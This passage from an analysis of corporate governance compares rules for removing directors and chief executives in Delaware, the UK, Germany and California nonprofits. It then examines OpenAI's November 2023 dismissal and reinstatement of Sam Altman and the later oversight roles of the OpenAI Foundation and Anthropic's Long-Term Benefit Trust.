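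The other exception is for cumulative voting, which helps minorities win seats. Justia's *2019 Delaware Code* (2019) gives the definition: each shareholder gets as many votes as he or she has shares, multiplied by the number of seats, and may put them all on one candidate. Take a company with 1,000 shares and nine seats. A minority with 101 shares has 909 votes. The majority has 899 shares and 8,091 votes, which come to only 899 for each of nine candidates. The minority can therefore be sure of electing one director. In general, where shareholders fill *n* seats at once, a group is sure of one seat if it holds more than

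1 / (*n* + 1)

of the shares.

Without a special rule, the majority could remove that director the next day. Section 141(k) therefore bars removal without cause if the votes against removal would be enough to elect the director under cumulative voting. Under this rule, investors with just over a tenth of Larkfield's shares could keep one safety-minded director on a nine-member board. The rule does not apply when shareholders remove the entire board at once.

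### Notice and a right to reply in the United Kingdom

British law also lets shareholders remove a director without giving a reason, but it guarantees the director a right to be heard. Section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires only an ordinary resolution, which passes if more votes are cast for it than against it. This power overrides any agreement between the company and the director.

Whoever proposes the removal must give special notice, which LegalVision's *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK?* puts at 28 days. Under section 169, the company must immediately send the director a copy of the notice. The director may speak at the meeting, even without owning shares, and may ask the company to send shareholders a written reply of reasonable length. If the reply arrives too late, or the company fails to send it, the director can have it read out at the meeting. A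 court can excuse the company from sending the reply if the director is abusing the right.

Shareholders cannot avoid the hearing by signing a written resolution instead. The official explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* give the right to be heard as the reason for requiring a meeting.

British directors therefore get something like the notice and hearing that the US Supreme Court required for Lisa Cook, although the shareholders don't have to prove anything. But this delays removal by four weeks, during which a leader could lobby shareholders or, at an AI developer, go ahead with the release that worried them.

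Section 168 does not displace other powers of removal, so a British company can also let its directors remove one another. In *Shuttleworth v Cox Bros* (1927), a company that had appointed directors for life changed its articles, the British equivalent of a charter and bylaws, to require a director to leave if the others asked in writing. Mr Shuttleworth, one of the directors, sued and lost. Lord Justice Bankes's judgment, reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Termination of Office*, held that the change was valid if a reasonable person could think it was for the company's benefit.

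Articles can also make a director almost impossible to remove. *Bushell v Faith* (1970) concerned a family company in which a brother and his two sisters each held 100 shares. Under its articles, a director's shares carried three votes each on any resolution to remove that director. When the sisters voted to remove their brother, he had 300 votes to their 200.

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the arrangement. Lord Reid agreed only "with some reluctance", because the clause was plainly meant to evade the law. Lord Donovan reasoned that Parliament knew companies gave some shares extra votes and had chosen not to forbid it. He added that small family firms might need to stop family quarrels from affecting the board. Lord Morris dissented because the clause made a director irremovable in practice.

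The clause worked even though the law required only a simple majority, because the articles set how many votes each share carried. *Shareholders v. Directors* (2016) treats the case as an example of how hard it can be even for controlling shareholders to remove a director. The London Stock Exchange has refused to list companies with such clauses. Founders of technology companies more often hold shares with extra votes on every question, which protects them at least as well.

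### Germany's vote of no confidence in a manager

A German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints the managers for up to five years and oversees them. Nobody may sit on both boards, so a dismissed manager has no seat on the supervisory board.

Section 84 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act (*AktG*, in English from juris) lets the supervisory board dismiss a manager early only for "grave cause". Its examples are a gross breach of duty, inability to manage the company properly, and a vote of no confidence by the shareholders' general meeting, unless the shareholders withdrew their confidence for clearly irrelevant reasons.

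This rule is the closest of the company-law rules described here to a parliamentary vote of no confidence, because lost confidence is itself a legal ground for dismissal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice read that ground broadly in November 2016. Wolf, in *Revocation of an appointment to the management board*, explains that shareholders need not give reasons, that the manager need not have done anything wrong, and that nobody has to give the manager a hearing first. The vote stands even if the shareholders' reasons later prove mistaken. A manager who challenges the dismissal must prove that the reasons were plainly arbitrary, although the court left open whether the burden of proof is sometimes lighter.

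The principle is much older than that ruling. In a 1954 German case recorded in the database of Austria's supreme court (OGH 1954), the company did not have to prove mismanagement once most of its shareholders had withdrawn their confidence.

Austria has a similar rule, and its courts have worked out the limits in more detail. The Supreme Court (OGH 1998) does not require the manager to be at fault. In 2006 it also accepted a disagreement over an important business decision as sufficient grounds, even if the manager may have been right. The court treats a withdrawal of confidence as improper if, for example, it is only a pretext for dismissal or the shareholders acted in bad faith. But it also requires the impropriety to be obvious to any reasonable outsider without closer investigation, so a well-disguised pretext would probably survive.

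Shareholders could therefore use such a vote against a manager who took too many risks or one who delayed a profitable product for more testing. In either case, a court would be unlikely to ask who was right about the danger.

Like a parliamentary vote, the German rule allows removal over lost confidence, but the shareholders' vote only permits the supervisory board to act. The general meeting cannot remove a manager itself, as Rose & Partner's *Management Board of the AG in Germany* explains. The supervisory board decides by majority, and it must make its own decision and check whether the shareholders' reasons were plainly arbitrary.

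If the supervisory board keeps the manager, shareholders may be unable to force the manager out. They need three-quarters of the votes cast to remove supervisory board members early, and the company's articles can require even more. Shareholders with 60% of the votes could therefore declare no confidence in a manager and still be unable to remove the board members who kept that manager. In some large companies, employees choose half of the supervisory board. Frankfurt School's *Corporate Governance in Germany* (2025) gives the size of these boards as 12, 16 or 20 members, so shareholders elect only 6, 8 or 10.

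The German rule protects against a bad leader better than many others in one respect, because a dismissal takes effect at once and stands unless a final court ruling overturns it. A German manager therefore has to contest the dismissal from out of office, unlike Cook, who stayed at the Federal Reserve during her case. This suits cases where the danger lies in what the leader might do during the dispute.

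Suppose Larkfield were a German stock corporation, and its supervisory board doubted that the chief executive's late report about overruling the safety committee was a gross breach of duty. The board's own loss of confidence is not among the examples of grounds for dismissal in section 84. A shareholders' vote of no confidence would be a ground, but the shareholders would probably know less than the board about the safety committee's warnings. To persuade them, the board might have to disclose technical details that it would rather keep from competitors.

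Removal is more direct in Germany's private limited company, the GmbH. Its shareholders can remove managing directors by a simple majority and can give them instructions, according to Lexology's *Corporate Governance Germany* (2022). The effect is closer to that of a parliamentary vote, since nobody else has to approve the result.

### Nonprofit boards that choose their own successors

Charities and similar nonprofits in California have no shareholders. Their officers "serve at the pleasure of the board" unless the nonprofit's own rules provide otherwise, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5213*. The board can therefore dismiss a chief executive over lost confidence, as a company board can, but the officer keeps any rights under their employment contract.

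The rules for removing directors depend on whether the nonprofit has members, meaning people who can vote for the board. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5222* lets members remove directors without cause. If there are fewer than 50 members, a majority of all of them must approve; otherwise, an ordinary vote of the members is usually enough. If the nonprofit has no members, a majority of the directors then in office can remove any director without cause.

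By contrast, the boards of California's for-profit companies generally cannot remove a director, because that power belongs to the shareholders (Allen Matkins, *The General Corporation Laws 25th Amendment*, 2018). A nonprofit without members has no equivalent of shareholders, so the law gives the power to its board.

Directors who remove someone without cause do not have to explain why. Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation Law* advises against listing reasons in the minutes. Leaving them out may reduce the risk of a lawsuit, but employees and the public then cannot tell whether the majority removed a troublemaker or a whistleblower.

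Control of a board that chooses its own members can shift quickly. Suppose a nonprofit with five directors controls an AI developer, and the developer's chief executive is one of the five. If the chief executive has two allies on the board, the three can remove the other two directors and choose their replacements. But if one ally joins the other two directors, those three can remove the chief executive from both the board and the job. Each side therefore has a reason to act first, which discourages open discussion. OpenAI's nonprofit board also had the power to choose its own members in November 2023, though Delaware law governed it.

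Delaware's company statute also covers nonprofits without shares, unless their charters provide otherwise, and applies its stockholder rules to their members. These rules give little help to a nonprofit with no members, which needs to write its own clear removal rules.

Nobody outside such a board can remove a director merely over lost confidence, because donors, employees and the public have no vote. Counsel Stack's *CORP Code § 5223* reproduces the rule that a court can remove a director only for fraud, dishonesty, a gross abuse of authority or discretion, or a breach of certain legal duties. The court may also bar the director from re-election for a time. In a nonprofit without members, only another director or the state's attorney general can sue for removal.

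The attorney general can start or join a case and must be notified when somebody else sues, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5223*. The attorney general comes closest to representing the public, but must prove the same faults as any other plaintiff. An attorney general who only thought that a board had become too trusting of its chief executive would have no grounds for removing anyone under this section.

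A dissenting director of a California charity can also sue over a breach of the charitable trust or over other directors' self-dealing, under provisions that Chief Justice Guerrero cites in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023). But a director who announces a plan to sue may lose the seat before filing, because the intended defendants can vote for removal without cause.

A nonprofit can give an outsider a role in choosing and removing its directors. California law lets a nonprofit's governing documents name a "designator", a person or body that chooses one or more of the directors. Unless those documents say otherwise, the designator can remove without cause any director it chose. The rest of the board can remove such a director without cause only if the designator agrees in writing.

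The board might still try to abolish the designator's role by amending the bylaws. The State Bar of California's *Nonprofit Omnibus Cleanup* (2009) explains that the governing documents can prevent this by also requiring a named outsider to approve amendments. With both provisions in place, an outside body could remove some of the overseers over lost confidence without going to court, and the board could not take that power away alone.

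### What a dismissal leaves in place

Dismissing a chief executive does not cancel their contract claims. The classic British case is *Southern Foundries v Shirlaw* (1940). In December 1933, Southern Foundries agreed to employ Mr Shirlaw for ten years as managing director, a post that only a director could hold. The company later adopted new articles that let another company, Federated Foundries, remove any Southern Foundries director. Federated removed Shirlaw as a director in March 1937, so he also lost his post as managing director.

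Most of the judges in the House of Lords held that Southern Foundries had broken its contract with Shirlaw, its managing director, and owed him damages, although Federated, its controlling shareholder, had made the decision to remove him. Lord Wright distinguished the power to dismiss from the right to dismiss. A company can always stop employing someone, but it may have to pay damages. An AI developer that gives an outside body power over its leadership could also owe damages if that body removes the chief executive, unless the chief executive's contract says what happens in that case.

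Section 168 of the British Companies Act expressly preserves a dismissed director's claims to compensation. In Germany, ordinary contract law determines what a dismissed manager can claim. A manager dismissed two years into a five-year contract could therefore seek pay for the other three, unless the contract ends with the appointment or the manager's own conduct justified ending it. Listed German companies must describe any promised severance pay in the pay policy they put to shareholders.

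A fixed term sometimes brings procedural rights too. In the Irish case *Glover v BLN* (1973), Mr Justice Kenny wrote that a person who holds an office at someone else's pleasure has no right to notice of the charges and a fair chance to answer them, but a person removed before a fixed term ends does. A board that wants to be able to remove a chief executive quickly should therefore avoid promising a fixed term, or at least agree on the procedure in advance.

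Large severance payments make it more expensive to remove a chief executive over lost confidence, so a board with weak evidence may hesitate. However, a chief executive who expects a fair payment has less reason to fight removal, and the company can attach conditions to the payment, such as resigning from the board.

The dismissed person also keeps any shares already owned outright. In Britain, a removed director who is also a shareholder may be able to complain of unfair treatment as a shareholder, according to Company Law Club's *Director's removal from office*. The votes attached to the shares can matter more than any lawsuit, because a former chief executive with voting control can use section 141(k) to remove the directors who carried out the dismissal, unless a staggered board or another special arrangement protects them.

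The table compares the main rules. "Ordinary notice" means that only the usual rules for calling a meeting apply.

| Post | Grounds | Who decides | Majority | Notice | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware company: chief executive | None | Board | Most directors present, by default | Ordinary notice | As the contract provides |
| Delaware company: director | None, but usually cause if the board is staggered; special rule for cumulative voting | Shareholders | Most shares entitled to vote | Ordinary notice | None under the removal rule |
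| UK company: director | None | Shareholders | Most votes cast | 28 days, with a right to reply | Contract claims survive |
| German stock corporation: manager | Grave cause, which includes a shareholders' vote of no confidence | Supervisory board | Most members of that board | No hearing needed after a no-confidence vote | Contract claims survive |
| German stock corporation: supervisory board member whom shareholders elected | None | Shareholders | Three-quarters of votes cast, or more if the articles say so | Ordinary notice | None under the removal rule |
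| California nonprofit: chief executive | None, by default | Board | Ordinary board vote | Ordinary notice | Contract claims survive |
| California nonprofit without members: director | None | Board | Most directors in office | Ordinary notice | None under the removal rule |
| California nonprofit: director, through a lawsuit | Fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse or breach of duty | Court | – | The attorney general must receive notice | None under the removal rule |

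## OpenAI in November 2023: a lawful removal that was reversed

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because the directors no longer trusted what he told them. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, so the dismissal did not fail for lack of authority.

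### A board of six

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money from investors, but capped their returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public. It also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, but had no seat on the board.

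By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three owned no shares in the company. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy centre. The board chose its own members and could dismiss the chief executive at will. With all six directors voting, a dismissal needed four votes, so Altman and Brockman needed only one ally to block it.

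The directors knew little about the company they controlled. They relied mostly on Altman's reports and on personal contacts, and the sessions where employees could talk to directors had lapsed during the pandemic. This account comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed about 260 people, as retold in a Chinese magazine article, 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered Toner's later testimony, this did not surprise Toner, because she "was used to the board not being very informed". She concluded that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee him.

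### How four directors lost confidence

The complaints began with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who wrote a list of criticisms in September 2022 and apparently gave it to Altman. She objected to constant panic and changing priorities, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not hear them from others. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes the list from evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

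Murati later told Toner that Altman promised different things to different people. For example, Murati and Sutskever had agreed on how Sutskever and another research leader, Jakub Pachocki, should divide their work. She asked Altman to keep to that plan when he spoke to Pachocki, but by her account, Altman told Pachocki something else.

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his testimony under oath in October 2025, before the trial. He had thought removal impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession, and Sutskever and the three independent directors became a majority.

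The independent directors asked Sutskever to collect evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

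The directors considered milder measures. According to Hao, Toner suggested setting Altman specific goals and assessing him after 12 months. Sutskever expected Altman to meet the goals without changing how he managed people. The directors also discussed removing only Brockman from the board.

A quarrel over a research paper made matters worse. In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a comparison of AI companies' behaviour. They wrote that the release of ChatGPT had increased the pressure on competitors, whereas Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude. Altman was angry that a director had criticised the company. According to Hao, Altman told Sutskever that another director agreed Toner should leave. Sutskever checked with that director, who denied it and had not yet read the paper.

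In a 2024 interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. But Sutskever also disliked the paper. He testified that publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her. Because the board was so divided, each side had a reason to act before the other did.

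### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told her that evening by video call. She accepted and said she was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and Microsoft. The directors had not consulted Microsoft or asked Altman to answer their concerns.

The next day, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was being fired. In its announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this made it harder for the directors to do their job, and that they had lost confidence in his leadership. They gave no examples. They also took Brockman off the board and expected him to stay as president, but he quit that afternoon, as TheWrap reported in *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President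 Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

About two hours after the announcement, the company held an all-staff meeting. Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific event had led to the decision. Sutskever replied that he could not give details.

On Saturday the executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its collapse would defeat the mission. Toner answered that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that OpenAI was not in such circumstances.

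That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI in 2020. Anthropic's leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors, especially Toner, were much more open to it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

By Sunday Murati was helping Altman return. The two exchanged 78 text messages between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if they were now determined to keep him out. Murati told him they wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and it would not be her. The directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the company that became the video site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, he held the post from 19 to 21 November. Search Engine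 Journal (2023) noted a report that a former head of GitHub, a platform for sharing code, had turned down the job.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter to the board threatening to accept his offer, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview with Murati. They wanted the directors to resign and Altman and Brockman to return. Murati's signature came first. Sutskever also signed, and he testified in 2026 that he did so to try to save the company, Fortune (2026) reports.

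Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Such a sale gives the staff of a private company a rare chance to turn shares into cash. Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt, and it went ahead only after his return.

On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not rejoin the board for the time being.

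### The review and the lawsuit

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December to investigate. WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings:

- The old board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman, and acted within it.
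- Its public statement accurately described its decision and reasons.
- The cause was a breakdown of trust. It was not a concern about the safety or security of products, the speed of development, the company's finances, or what OpenAI told investors, customers and business partners.
- The directors acted in a hurry. They gave important stakeholders no warning, did not investigate fully and did not let Altman respond.
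- They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems, and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, returned Altman to his seat and elected three more directors. It also tightened its policy on conflicts of interest and set up an anonymous hotline for employees to report wrongdoing.

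WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal. The directors were therefore free to keep him, but the finding does not mean that they were wrong to dismiss him.

Most of the detailed evidence became public later, through Musk's lawsuit. The trial produced sworn testimony about Altman's honesty but no ruling on it. Musk lost because he had sued too late. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he promised to appeal, but according to Fortune (2026), the judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult.

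### Was the dismissal about safety?

Several pieces of evidence support WilmerHale's view that it was not. Fortune (2023) reported that, during the weekend after the dismissal, the company told employees that the decision was not a response to its safety practices or to any malfeasance, and blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Much of Sutskever's memo concerned quarrels between executives, including some in which he had a personal interest, such as the one with Pachocki. Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related".

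The former directors describe the stakes differently. When OpenAI published the summary, Toner and McCauley replied that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*, 2024). Toner testified in 2026 that no single event had caused the dismissal and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. On this view, directors cannot judge whether the company is being careful if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

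Some of the directors' examples did concern safety. In late 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives both examples and a financial one, which was that the directors had not known Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said he did not profit from it.

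Another example shows how the evidence went from second-hand to first-hand. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the board that reviewed models for safety. Sutskever had not witnessed the conversation, and under questioning he conceded that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had wanted it to be. Murati had been there, and she later testified under oath that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). The directors could have had her first-hand account in 2023 if she had been willing to put her name to it.

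Altman denies the central charge. He testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called himself honest and trustworthy and criticised how the directors handled his removal.

WilmerHale had access to far more evidence than the public does, but its conclusions warrant caution because it worked for a committee of the board that had replaced Altman's critics, and OpenAI published only a summary. However, Sutskever, who had good reason to question the review, said under oath that he knew of nothing that cast doubt on the independence of Taylor or Summers.

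The two accounts are compatible. WilmerHale concluded that the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous product or slow development. It also accepted as accurate their statement that Altman's lack of candour had interfered with their work, which included checking how OpenAI handled risky technology. If a chief executive reports three safety approvals when there was one, the directors have a reason to worry about safety even if the product turns out to be harmless. Sutskever made a similar connection when he testified in court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, according to a Reuters report carried by 97.9 WEVE.

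It is therefore most defensible to say that the directors dismissed Altman over candour, which mattered to them partly because of safety. That made their decision hard to defend in public, because it is harder for employees to assess a claim that the chief executive has misled directors in private over several years than a claim that a particular model is dangerous.

### Why legal power was not enough

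It is tempting to reason that the board had the power to dismiss Altman, so it could remove him. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him.
2. It could state its reasons publicly, in enough detail to persuade people.
3. It had a successor who would take the job and stay in it.
4. The staff, the investors and the company supplying the computers would accept the result.

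The board had the legal authority to remove Sam Altman. Four of the six directors agreed, and they needed no grounds. Delaware's default rule requires every director to consent to a written decision made without a meeting, but a nonprofit's charter can set a different rule, so four signatures may have been enough. WilmerHale mentioned no such defect in its published findings.

The premise about public reasons failed within hours. The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but would not say what he had concealed, which made them look evasive too. They had some real difficulty explaining, because they had many small incidents rather than a single damning document, and much of the evidence came from Murati, who still worked at OpenAI and did not want to tell her colleagues about her part. But some of their examples did not depend on her. Toner had discovered the error about the GPT-4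 approvals herself, and the directors could have explained it in two sentences.

On Sunday the board wrote that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. This did not help its case, since it repeated Friday's accusation in stronger language. Employees had also heard that safety practices were not the issue, which ruled out the explanation that might have mattered most to those who had joined OpenAI for its mission.

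The directors named a successor when they dismissed Altman, as a German constructive vote requires. But a candidate for chancellor has normally campaigned for the job and has a party's support, whereas Murati had one evening to consider it. Toner testified that Murati did not want to continue as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Murati's own support would have made the decision legitimate to many employees, but Toner said that Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out and did not realize how much she could influence the outcome.

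Murati describes her conduct differently. At a conference in June 2026, she said that she had acted quickly once she saw that the decision might destroy the company. She wanted to restore order and keep the team together, and believed that OpenAI would probably have collapsed otherwise. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports that her decisions had seemed clear to her at each moment. Both versions may be sincere. Either way, the directors had risked the company on Murati's support without testing it. Her replacement, Shear, came from outside the company and had no following among the staff.

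The premise that others would accept the result failed most completely. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but nine in ten threatened to leave, which would have left the directors in control of a company with almost no staff. Microsoft's offer meant that employees would avoid most of what people usually lose by resigning in protest. They could also continue their research elsewhere, with the same colleagues and the same supplier of computers.

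The letter was not a reliable measure of trust in Altman, because two of his critics signed it. Murati stood by her criticisms and testified that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had written the memo accusing him of lying. Some employees surely admired Altman, but others may have feared for the company, the share sale or their standing among colleagues who were posting messages of support online. A member of parliament who distrusts a prime minister may vote to keep the government for similar reasons.

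The independent directors owned no shares, so they would not have lost money if the company's value fell. This was meant to protect their judgement, and it may be one reason they held out as long as they did, but it did not protect them against a threat to the organisation itself. It also gave employees a reason to suspect that the directors did not care what the staff stood to lose. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

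### Would better preparation have changed the outcome?

Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. In his memo, he suggested that they speak to colleagues including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. When a lawyer asked why not, he said it had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that a second-hand report should lead to further investigation. A few interviews would have given the directors either stronger examples or a reason to stop.

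More care would also have meant less secrecy, and the directors had sensible reasons to keep the plan to themselves. If one of the four had changed sides, a vote of all six would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed. He was already trying to get Toner off the board, and Sutskever had recently agreed with him about that. The small number of people involved was a bigger problem than a shortage of time. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever spent about a year collecting evidence and had long discussed the dismissal with Murati.

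Some preparation would have carried little extra risk. The directors could have drafted a fuller statement with verified examples and had a lawyer check it. Before they voted, they could have asked Murati whether she would tell the staff about her own experience with Altman. She already knew about the complaints, so the question would have revealed little to her. If she had refused, they would have learned, while they could still change their plans, that they had no successor. They could also have waited until after the share sale, or promised at once that it would go ahead.

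Microsoft was a harder problem for the directors. Nadella might have told Altman if they had warned him, but without a warning he would learn of the dismissal at almost the same time as everyone else. Either way, he could offer the staff jobs, because Microsoft had the money and the computers. He also had a large investment to protect and strongly preferred Altman. A better explanation of the dismissal might have made him hesitate, but it would not have given the directors any leverage over him.

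With better preparation, the directors would probably have explained their decision better to the public and might have secured a successor. Whether Altman's removal would then have lasted depends on how many employees would have stayed if Murati had defended it with examples from her own experience. Perhaps enough would have stayed to make Microsoft's offer less threatening. It seems more likely that the directors would have reached a compromise on better terms, such as one that reinstated Altman but kept more of his critics on the board.

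Murati believed that OpenAI would have fallen apart without Altman, but nobody can now test what would have happened if she had not worked for his return. Her prediction also leaves out the option of staying on as chief executive and telling her colleagues in November 2023 what she later told the court.

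## Overseers placed above the board: the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Neither body can normally dismiss a chief executive itself, because choosing officers is the board's job under Delaware law. If either body loses confidence in a leader, it has to persuade the directors to act or replace them with people who will.

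An overseer above the board can step in when the board has grown too close to the chief executive, which shareholders often can't do because the founders hold most of the votes. But the overseer also adds a step to removing a leader, and a leader who expects to be dismissed can use the extra time to resist.

### The terms OpenAI accepted in 2025

OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit kept control of it along with 26% of the shares, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan for a year and agreed not to object once OpenAI had made written commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the plan, counts 20 commitments.

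The most important commitment for removal gives the Foundation's board power over the company's directors. Under the terms that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the board has "the sole power and authority" to appoint directors, and it can also remove them. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, describes the same commitment. In both texts "sole" applies only to appointing, so others, such as the shareholders, might also be able to remove a director, although the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

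The Foundation holds these powers through a special class of shares, called Class N, and keeps them only as long as it keeps the shares. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but there it means shares with almost no votes.)

The attorneys general also changed what OpenAI's directors must weigh. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance profit against other interests, but according to Delaware News, OpenAI's must put the safety mission before shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the rule more strictly, saying that the company may consider only the mission when it makes decisions about safety and security.

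This could protect directors who dismiss a chief executive at great cost to investors, but it is debatable whether a dismissal is itself a decision about safety. Directors could make a strong case that it was if they had removed a leader for misreporting the results of a safety review. The case would be weaker if they had acted on a general loss of trust, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, and they would have to rely on the business judgement rule instead.

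Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, but maintained that the restructuring went against the nonprofit's charitable mission. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, also thinks the terms are stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants.

### Two boards with many of the same people

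Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so the Foundation's board consists largely of the people it is supposed to oversee. At least two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve only on the Foundation's board. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

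To see what difference two such people can make, suppose the Foundation has nine directors: Kolter, Christiano and the seven members of the commercial board. One of the seven is the chief executive, and there are two ways to remove him.

The commercial board can dismiss him directly, which takes four of its seven votes if everyone attends. If only three of the seven want him gone, the motion fails, and the Foundation's power comes into play:

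1. The three vote with Kolter and Christiano on the Foundation's board, and win by five votes to four.
2. The Foundation removes the four commercial directors who support the chief executive, including the chief executive himself.
3. The Foundation appoints new directors in their place.
4. The new commercial board dismisses the chief executive and appoints a successor.

If both separate directors favour removal, the number of votes needed among the other seven falls from four to three. If the Foundation had four separate directors who all favoured removal, two of those seven votes would be enough. If it had no separate directors, its power would add almost nothing, since the same people would be voting twice.

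The longer route also lets the Foundation remove the chief executive as a director, which a Delaware board cannot do when it dismisses him. He would, however, keep any seat he held on the Foundation's own board, and the four directors who voted in the minority would still be on it. If one of the five directors in the majority later changed sides, the Foundation could reverse everything by the same procedure.

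The example also assumes that three people would vote against the chief executive after his supporters had outvoted them at another meeting, possibly on the same day. That would be hard for directors who work with him and one another every month.

Money may make it harder for the Foundation to dismiss OpenAI's leaders. At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation, the Foundation's 26% stake is worth about $220 billion. If a dismissal cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, the Foundation would lose about $44 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work. A conscientious director would have to take that loss seriously even if they owned no shares. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

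### Halting a release instead of removing the leader

The Foundation also has milder powers. Its Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to change its safety procedures, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

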